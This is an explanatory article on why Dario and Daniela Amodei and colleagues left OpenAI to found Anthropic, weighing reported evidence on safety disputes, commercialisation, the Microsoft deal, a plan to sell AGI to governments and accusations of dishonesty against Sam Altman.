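# Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

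## Who left OpenAI, and how did the safety story begin?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in early 2021 with a group of colleagues from OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT. It has since become one of OpenAI's main rivals. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is now a public company worth about $1 trillion.

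The common account of the departure is that OpenAI had begun to put commercial aims ahead of safety. Safety here means the work and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including a catastrophe for humanity. Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*, for example, says the founders left over OpenAI's "lack of commitment to safety". In a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin also cite safety concerns, but they add personal grievances and a fight over power and credit. Their sources were current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so few can have been neutral.

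### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk as its main funder. In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, the lab published the OpenAI Charter, which stated the principles it would follow. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented the charter mainly as news that OpenAI was committing fully to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

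OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. In the merge-and-assist clause, it made a more unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected to need substantial resources, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. So OpenAI did not appear to break the Charter by raising a great deal of money and building the strongest models it could. Anyone who thought it had strayed from the Charter had to object to how it was doing these things.

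In March 2019, OpenAI introduced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit to raise money. It explained in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited it. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their stake. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm the same year, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*.

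In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. But in May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Soon afterwards it launched an API, an interface through which other companies' software can send prompts to the model and get text back. *Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020) called the API the company's first commercial product. In the argument about Anthropic, "commercialisation" means this move from publishing research to selling access to models.

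### The people

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training, came to OpenAI from Google in mid-2016 and rose to vice president of research. He and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he set the lab's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. His sister, Daniela Amodei, had been a young executive at the payments company Stripe. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, knew her from Stripe and recruited her. Her last post at OpenAI was vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Sam Altman was chief executive, and Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer when OpenAI set up its capped-profit company.

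Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, held one of the five OpenAI board seats that went to non-employees in March 2019. He had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and took the dangers of AI seriously early on.

Hagey and Jin, in To Vima, describe a group house in San Francisco where the Amodeis and Karnofsky lived in 2016 and where Brockman visited to debate the right way to build AI. When these people later fell out over how to run a lab, they were also one another's friends, relatives and bosses, which makes it hard to separate a dispute of principle from a personal one.

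The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 and soon afterwards launches the API |
| December 2020 | OpenAI's staff learn that Dario Amodei is leaving; the public announcement follows on 29 December |
| January 2021 | Anthropic's founding, by the company's own dating |
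| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first $124 million of funding |

Anthropic's founding date is slightly uncertain. The company said in a later funding announcement that it was founded at "the beginning of 2021", while AI Business found public records showing that it registered in California on 3 February.

### How many people left

Counts run from seven to about fourteen, mostly because people are counting different things.

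Anthropic counts seven co-founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, names the two Amodeis "together with our five other co-founders". The other five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) also refers to seven former OpenAI leaders.

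The eighth is Ben Mann, who helped develop GPT-3 and left with the same group. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the filing that he has been part of the company since its founding and that people often call him a co-founder, but that its other references to co-founders leave him out. Less than two weeks earlier, as Dina notes, the company had called him "cofounder Ben Mann", and after the filing a spokesperson said the title was still fair. The footnote serves only to separate Mann from the seven who will decide how to vote a special share that carries 50.1% of shareholders' voting power. Either count is defensible, but seven is the formal one, and Dario Amodei was already using it at an event in 2024, before the filing.

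The higher figures include early employees who came from OpenAI. Hagey and Jin, in To Vima, write that the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees". AI Business counted eleven people in June 2021, the Amodeis and nine others, but its list omits Olah and Kaplan. Including them brings the total to thirteen, or the Amodeis plus eleven, which is consistent with Hagey and Jin's figure. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported a similar number, around twelve others.

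In December 2020, OpenAI described the departures as "a handful". That looks low, though it may have been fair at the time, because people left over several weeks. AI Business places most of the exits between December and January. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread that began when the news broke, one commenter used LinkedIn profiles to date the departures, from Daniela Amodei's in December to research scientist Amanda Askell's in February. The capped-profit company had employed around 100 people in March 2019 and had presumably grown by the time they left.

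Some people who left that winter did not go to Anthropic. The best known is Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) since 2017. He left at the end of January 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety. Jacob Jackson left to work on his own project. Meanwhile, Jan Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team.

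So the exits that winter were not a single walkout by OpenAI's safety researchers. The Anthropic group also included Tom Brown, who was not a safety researcher but had been the lead engineer on GPT-3, the model OpenAI was now selling.

### What people said at the time

OpenAI gave the first public explanation on 29 December 2020, and mentioned no disagreement. It wrote that Amodei and his colleagues were planning a new project that they said would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. OpenAI also quoted Amodei from a staff meeting earlier that month, where he thanked Altman and told his colleagues that "we share the same goal" of safe AGI for humanity's benefit.

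OpenAI's farewell post is weak evidence about motive, because OpenAI wrote it and both sides had reason to be gracious. Its one hint concerns products and research, so it bears on commercialisation much more directly than on safety. In the same post, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together, and said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. If the people leaving did want more distance between research and products, OpenAI was moving in the opposite direction.

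Outsiders soon read the news as being about safety. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one reader wrote, before learning that Christiano had left too, that the loss of Amodei, Olah and Clark made OpenAI look worse for AI risk. This was a sensible guess based on who was leaving, since the departure of people who care about safety might mean that something is wrong with safety there. A later commenter estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread had ended up at Anthropic, but the thread had opened with someone asking whether anyone knew what the new project was.

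Five months later, Anthropic (2021) introduced itself in *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* as "an AI safety and research company". It would work on large AI systems that were reliable and that people could steer and interpret. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. The company listed its team's earlier research, from GPT-3 to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but did not name OpenAI or give a reason for leaving. Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research for the time being, which fits what OpenAI had reported in December.

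Anthropic's legal papers from 2021 contain no more about why its founders left OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes the purpose the company gave in them, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. All of this is evidence of what the founders wanted Anthropic to be. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that OpenAI wasn't a safety company, though readers could easily infer that from how Anthropic described itself.

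On 2 June 2021, AI Business covered Anthropic's funding with a section headed "Schism". It described OpenAI as having turned from a nonprofit into a "revenue generator" and "something of a Microsoft vassal", citing Microsoft's $1 billion investment, OpenAI's use of a Microsoft supercomputer and Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. But it did not say why the founders had left. Tech Brew's coverage the same day was milder. It discussed Anthropic's aims alongside the biases that GPT-3 absorbs from internet text, and noted that OpenAI was also working on safety by adding human reviewers and building a system to monitor how customers used the model.

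By 2023, journalists were mentioning Dario Amodei's motive for leaving when they introduced him. Fortune (2023), presenting an interview with him, wrote that he had quit because he wanted to build "a more trusted model". Built In's unqualified statement that the founders left over safety is part of this later coverage.

### Three claims in one

The common account often combines three claims: that the founders left over safety, over commercialisation, and over Microsoft's 2019 investment and its terms. The claims are related, since a lab with customers may face pressure to release models early, and a large investor may add to it. But each can be true or false on its own, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

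A lab that sells nothing can still be reckless if it publishes dangerous research or trains ever larger models without checking what they can do. Someone could therefore have left OpenAI over safety concerns like these without objecting to the API. The founders also did not object to profit as such, since they made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. AI Business explained in 2021 that this is a for-profit company that must tell its stockholders every other year how it is serving the public, with no audit of whether it does.

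People could also have left over commercialisation without worrying about catastrophe. Product work takes staff and computing power away from research, and a researcher might resent that for ordinary professional reasons. The phrase about less product development and more research fits this explanation as well as it fits a worry about safety. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the founders objected to while still at OpenAI.

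The Microsoft claim is the narrowest of the three, because a person could accept customers and outside investors and still object to Microsoft or to an exclusive licence. It also fits the timing poorly, since Microsoft invested in 2019 and the Amodeis stayed until the end of 2020. If the deal led them to leave, it did so slowly, or through what OpenAI went on to do with the money. Even if all three claims are true, the quarrels with Altman and Brockman may have determined when, or even whether, anyone resigned.

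## What have the founders said, and does their record fit it?

Dario Amodei has given several explanations for the departure, the first of them before he left. In 2023 he talked about shared beliefs, and by 2026 he was talking about dishonesty.

### The 2020 memo

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI will bring. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

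The memo is probably the best guide to what he wanted, because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. It supports much of the common account. He thought OpenAI leaned too far towards the market, and he proposed an alternative with safety research at its centre. But he also wanted the market to make up a quarter of the mix, so he can't have objected to selling things altogether.

Hagey and Jin don't report what the percentages measure. The percentages could refer to staff, money, or which aim should win when the two conflict, so it is hard to check whether Anthropic has kept to the mix. By the time Amodei wrote the memo, a group had already formed around him to start a new company, so he may have been working out a pitch for that company as much as explaining a grievance.

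### From shared beliefs to dishonesty

At a conference in July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei why he had left. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei answered that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did. The first was that models keep getting better as developers train them with more computing power. The second was that this scaling would not give models good values, so they needed safety work as well. He said the members of the group trusted each other and wanted to work together, so they started a company.

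He criticised nobody in that answer, which also makes it incomplete, because most people who hold a belief more strongly than their colleagues don't resign over it.

In November 2024, Dario Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the claim that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal was "False", though there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied that they had disliked commercialisation, saying that his team had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it. He said the disagreement was about how to get to very powerful AI cautiously, honestly and in a way that gave people reason to trust the organisation. He said safety had always been part of OpenAI's "messaging", and asked how to make it more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

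He then told Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, especially when that person is your boss. He said you should instead take some people you trust and carry out your own vision, and that others will copy it if it works. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", meaning companies compete to behave well because good behaviour attracts staff and customers.

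His denial about commercialisation doesn't fit easily with other evidence. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 report in The Atlantic. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the report, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI and thought it betrayed the lab's original freedom from having to make money. The memo and the line about less product development in OpenAI's farewell post also suggest this.

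The memo and the denial could both be true. Amodei may have been content to sell GPT-3 while thinking that sales had too much influence over everything else, in which case he could fairly deny that "we didn't like commercialization." But the memo deserves more weight, because in 2024 he was running a company that sold access to its own models and had an obvious reason not to sound hostile to the practice.

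By 2026 Amodei was much blunter. Early that year, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military uses AI, and Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for it. In a March message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", as Hagey and Jin report in To Vima.

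Three months later he said much the same in public. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Emily Chang asked him what had really happened. He said there had been disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He found it hard to stay because he felt he couldn't trust someone whose values were not what they claimed. He spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", without naming Altman in that answer. Business Today also quotes him as saying in the interview that the market and public opinion would count for more than any "drama" about who left and why. Altman has defended himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

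This is a real change, but not a reversal. Amodei had already told Fridman that a person in his position "might think they're dishonest", though he added that the person might be wrong. His remark about recruiting also implied doubt about whether OpenAI's leaders meant what they said on safety. In 2026 he dropped the hypothetical. His ranking of the reasons is also new. Someone who had heard only the 2023 answer would have assumed the difference over safety was enough to make him leave, and he now says it wasn't.

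However, if you think a company may build something that could cause a catastrophe, its leaders' honesty is a safety question. Amodei could have tolerated an honest disagreement about how much testing a model needs and still concluded that he couldn't rely on anything OpenAI's leaders promised about testing. But people also come to distrust a boss over promotions and broken promises that have little to do with catastrophe, and he didn't tell Chang which kind of dishonesty he had in mind.

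Amodei also had more to gain from the accusation in 2026 than before. To Vima carries Hagey and Jin's report that Anthropic's staff know its brand strategy as the "healthy alternative" to rivals, and that Amodei has compared those rivals to tobacco companies. A founding story about untrustworthy leaders at OpenAI suits that strategy. He made the accusation to his own staff before he made it on camera, which counts somewhat in his favour, although he was in the middle of a fight with OpenAI at the time.

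### The other founders

The other founders may have had different reasons from Dario Amodei's. Daniela Amodei has described the group as "running towards something", which is close to what her brother told Fridman about pursuing a vision, but is also a polite way to talk about a former employer. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, she presented its "safety-first" culture as the main difference between it and other technology companies.

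Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, left on affectionate terms with at least some of his colleagues. According to 龙's retelling of Roose's report, he typed "I love you all" into the chat at the end of a staff video call in December 2020, and OpenAI then cut off all seven people who were leaving at once.

The most useful testimony about the group as a whole is second-hand. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. These employees gave safety as much weight as trust, while Amodei gave it less when he spoke to Chang. Their accounts don't establish whether the five other co-founders (Clark, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish)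 and Ben Mann, who left with them, all saw it the same way, and it would be a little surprising if they did.

Anthropic doesn't mention OpenAI on the cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed for its sale of shares to the public. It describes itself as a public benefit corporation and calls this structure "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety. It also describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust resembles the nonprofit board that kept control of OpenAI's capped-profit company, so the founders evidently still favored putting people without a financial interest above the investors.

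The strength of that check is doubtful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the whole filing, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. He also found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. But a share prospectus is poor evidence of the founders' motives in 2020, because companies write prospectuses to satisfy regulators and attract investors.

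Before ringing the opening bell at the stock exchange in November, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Five months earlier, he had told Chang that disagreements over safety were not enough to make him leave OpenAI. Both statements can be true, since a company's purpose can differ from its founders' reasons for quitting their last jobs. But most people who hear about the purpose will assume it explains why the founders left.

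### Did they speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI risk think the founders' record at OpenAI undermines their account of why they left. They say these researchers did more than almost anyone to bring powerful AI closer, and then founded a company that did the same.

The record shows that the founders pushed hard for scale. In 2017 Dario Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is mainly a matter of size. The essay is credited with steering OpenAI towards large language models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually, because that would be more predictable. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman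 and Sutskever backed him.

The group also published what it learned. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven founders, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" with other researchers. The paper gives formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Anyone with a large budget could now estimate what performance their money would buy. Brown was then first author on the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

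The critics argue that without all this, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived later, perhaps by several years. They point out that Google had invented the underlying design but held back from building on it at that scale. After seeing GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked for more resources, and their executives mostly turned them down.

That last fact can also support the founders' case. If GPT-3 left executives elsewhere unmoved, then ChatGPT set off the race, and OpenAI released it almost two years after the group had left. But ChatGPT built on their work. It came out of the GPT line, and OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Amodei's team had helped develop, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The critics' "several years" is a guess, and so is the opposite claim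 that someone else would soon have done the same. The founders probably sped things up, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

The founders argue in their defence that serious safety work requires frontier models. Amodei had a concrete version of this argument in 2019. His team had been testing human feedback on a simulated figure that learned to do backflips, and he wanted to try the method on something that mattered more. He told Hao that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". GPT-1 was too weak for that, so his safety research gave him a reason to build a bigger model.

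After GPT-2, OpenAI worried that larger models could be dangerous. Amodei concluded that the lab should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it could get ahead of less careful competitors and use the extra time to make its models safe.

This was a reasonable plan if OpenAI could keep its lead and would use it to improve safety. OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API within weeks of introducing the model, and Amodei says he was involved in the commercial side. Publishing the scaling laws is harder to defend, because a lab that wants to stay ahead of reckless rivals shouldn't show them how to catch up. The critics add that much of the safety work that followed was superficial, and that any company would have done it to keep its customers happy.

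Amodei's other defence is the race to the top, the idea that a company can lead others to copy its good practices. This also requires being a leading company, since few would copy one that had fallen behind. His example to Fridman was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Olah and one of Anthropic's first teams worked on it for three or four years when it had no apparent commercial use. According to Amodei, other companies then set up their own teams, partly to avoid looking less responsible. That is some evidence for the theory, although he is not a neutral witness and interpretability may cost a company far less than holding back a product.

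None of this shows that the founders were insincere, because people can care a great deal about a danger and still make it worse. Amodei was the one who wanted to build larger models faster, and in 2023 he listed faith in scaling first among the group's shared beliefs. That rules out one popular account, that cautious researchers left because OpenAI was scaling up too quickly. If he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety, it must have been about something else, such as when to release models or who should control them.

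### The researchers who chose OpenAI

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment team, so he evidently thought he could do good work there. He knew several of the people involved, having written the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback with Amodei, Brown and Christiano. If OpenAI had plainly given up on safety by the end of 2020, he and other safety researchers should have avoided it.

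That fits what Amodei said in 2026 better than it fits the simplest version of the safety story. A newcomer could judge OpenAI's research plans from outside, but could not easily tell whether its leaders kept their word to senior staff. Leike later moved to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had stayed when the Amodeis left. Their moves may mean that the people who left in 2020 saw problems at OpenAI early, or equally that OpenAI changed after 2021 or that Anthropic became an attractive place to work.

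### What they did at Anthropic

The best evidence in the founders' favour is Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2022 not to release Claude, its working chatbot. Some of its roughly 50 employees feared that a release would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots, and Amodei shared enough of that fear to keep Claude private (Rajiv Singh, Open Magazine, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March. Asked about the delay two years later, Amodei said he suspected it had been the right thing to do.

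Less than two years after leaving OpenAI, the founders gave up a chance to release a model first. The decision matches the plan Amodei had argued for at OpenAI, which was to build the model and hold off on releasing it.

The company's later behaviour is harder to reconcile with a mix of 75% public good. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more powerful AI) and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Safety advocates used to criticise OpenAI for roughly this position.

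Many of those advocates have now turned against Anthropic. When its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The same day, *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a statement against Anthropic whose signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners. They also included Beff Jezos, a prominent voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster, so the signatories can't all have had the same complaint. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that it was still trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

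Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is weak evidence about why seven people resigned six years earlier. Competition and investors could have changed the founders since then, just as Amodei seems to have thought they were changing OpenAI. He told Fridman in 2024 that he did not think anyone could trust AI companies, including his own, to keep their voluntary safety promises without oversight.

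## Did the Microsoft deal and the search for money drive them out?

From 2017 on, OpenAI wanted far more money than its donors were giving it, and several of Dario Amodei's worst arguments with its leaders were about where to get it. Much of the detail comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They spoke to Altman and more than a hundred people close to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Tech Brew reports that they also drew on over 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Notes from the time are usually better evidence than memories, but these give only Amodei's view of people he had come to distrust.

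### Selling AGI to governments

In the autumn of 2017, as Musk was pulling back, Amodei hired Page Hedley as an ethics and policy adviser. Hedley gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab could coordinate AI companies and eventually help create something like an international regime for advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, Brockman took from it the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so that the sale would not destabilise the world order. That group includes Russia and China. Amodei thought selling to them would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

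Farrow and Marantz describe a more aggressive plan. In their version, which PC Gamer summarises in *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then policy director and now at Anthropic, called it "a prisoner's dilemma". Each country would feel it had to pay because the others might, even if all of them would be safer if nobody did. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that Hedley summarised the premise as being that OpenAI might sell a hugely destructive technology to Putin, and said the executives did not dispute his summary.

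These versions give Brockman nearly opposite aims, since selling to every power at once is meant to keep them equal, while a bidding war is meant to make them afraid of falling behind. Kevin Roose's report in The Atlantic is closer to The New Yorker's. In 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever came up with the plan together. They reasoned that governments would sooner or later take AGI away from private companies on national security grounds, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's report, adds that the plan began as an alliance in which countries would develop AGI jointly and share the gains, and only later became a contest for priority access.

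That sequence may explain OpenAI's denials, since the company could be describing how the idea started while its critics describe how it ended up. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed "at a high level" how to encourage cooperation between nations. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Mowshowitz, who quotes long passages of the New Yorker article, thinks its evidence shows the plan was "actually rather serious".

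Still, a flat denial is hard to believe. Farrow and Marantz cite documents from the time and report that executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor. Before either magazine printed the story, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a podcaster he had heard "from multiple people" about a planned bidding war between the United States, China and Russia, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. His version is hearsay, but he had no part in founding Anthropic.

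In December 2017, Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the fundraising plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy, according to 龙. 量子位 writes that he also asked how a lab that traded future access to AGI for money could still show that it was working for all of humanity. So the plan made him think about resigning, but his reasons were mostly about what governments might do with AGI, which makes this a dispute about safety as well as money.

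Reporters disagree about when OpenAI abandoned the plan. The New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes says executives dropped it later the same month, after several employees talked about quitting. Landymore, paraphrasing the same article, says this happened months later. In 龙's summary of Roose, OpenAI shelved the plan because Microsoft got involved, which would put the decision in 2019. The New Yorker's own wording deserves more trust than a paraphrase of it, though people may have kept discussing the idea after the company dropped it. In any case, Amodei stayed for another three years.

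Altman was also trying to raise government money in 2017. He warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." Landymore reports that one official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch.

### The vote on the capped-profit company

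While OpenAI was setting up its capped-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Daniela Amodei's husband, objected that the change severely undervalued the nonprofit.

The nonprofit was handing its research, staff and reputation to a new company in return for control and any returns above the cap. An investor who put $10 million into the first round could take out as much as $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI answered such worries by saying that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity. That argument holds if OpenAI builds AGI and earns enormous sums from it. If it only becomes a very successful company, the investors and employees could take most of the money, and the nonprofit could get nothing from its claim to returns above the cap.

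Karnofsky said, "I can't do that in good faith," according to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He voted against the change, according to notes from the time. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate, and the minutes list Karnofsky as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI, which gave the reporters the minutes, says that several employees remember him abstaining.

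The two sides dispute the accuracy of the minutes, so the minutes can't settle the matter. The employees' memories are better evidence for OpenAI's account, although they are years old and relayed by OpenAI. The quoted passage doesn't identify who wrote the notes, but if Amodei did, they come from Karnofsky's brother-in-law.

The vote is weak evidence about why anyone left. Karnofsky was a director, not one of the employees who resigned, and the Anthropic founders later raised money from investors themselves. But if the notes are right, Karnofsky, a close relative of the Amodeis, believed that OpenAI had misrecorded his vote to avoid scrutiny.

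### The Microsoft deal, step by step

Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported the public terms. Microsoft received a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. Its Azure cloud service would become OpenAI's preferred platform, so some of the money would probably return to Microsoft as fees. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for commercialising any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. The companies did not publish the exact terms.

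Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety researchers worried that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment for months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in The Information. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but Microsoft's commercial rights stopped at AGI, so a model that might count as AGI would have made it unclear what Microsoft was buying.

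During the negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Altman agreed to the top one, which was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. He confronted Altman, who denied it existed. Amodei then pointed to the text and read it aloud, and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. This is The New Yorker's account, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and Altman says he does not remember it.

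Not remembering a confrontation doesn't amount to denying that Microsoft had the veto. Roose's account also includes a veto but differs on what Altman did. In 龙's summary, Amodei insisted that Microsoft must not be able to block a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry out the clause. Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei believed that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied about it.

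Altman may have denied the provision first and blamed Microsoft once he had to admit it, or one of the accounts may have the exchange wrong. The difference is serious because Altman deceived no one if he lost an argument with Microsoft and said so. The published reports agree that Microsoft had a veto and that Amodei felt deceived. But Amodei's notes are a major source for The New Yorker's version, and he is the obvious source for what Roose's version says he believed, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent evidence against Altman.

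### What a veto on mergers would stop

In the Charter clause, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to reaching AGI before it did. The clause does not mention mergers. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

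The idea of merging comes from OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of its capped-profit company, a year after the Charter. OpenAI said the Charter meant it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors then received less or nothing.

A veto would have let Microsoft stop OpenAI from merging its staff, models and computers with another lab's. A merger is the strongest form of the promise, because two labs that merge can't race each other. A lab that has only promised to stop can start again, and its researchers can leave for a third company that never made the promise.

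A veto on mergers would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from halting its own work on AGI, sharing safety research, lending people to the other project or publishing what it knew. Other parts of the contract might have made some forms of cooperation difficult, particularly giving away computing power that came from Microsoft. But OpenAI had said that every investor signed an agreement putting the Charter ahead of their financial stake. With such an agreement, Microsoft would have had little ground for complaint if OpenAI stopped competing and the investment lost its value. It is unclear whether the veto or the Charter would have won out if Microsoft had tried to block a merger that the Charter seemed to call for.

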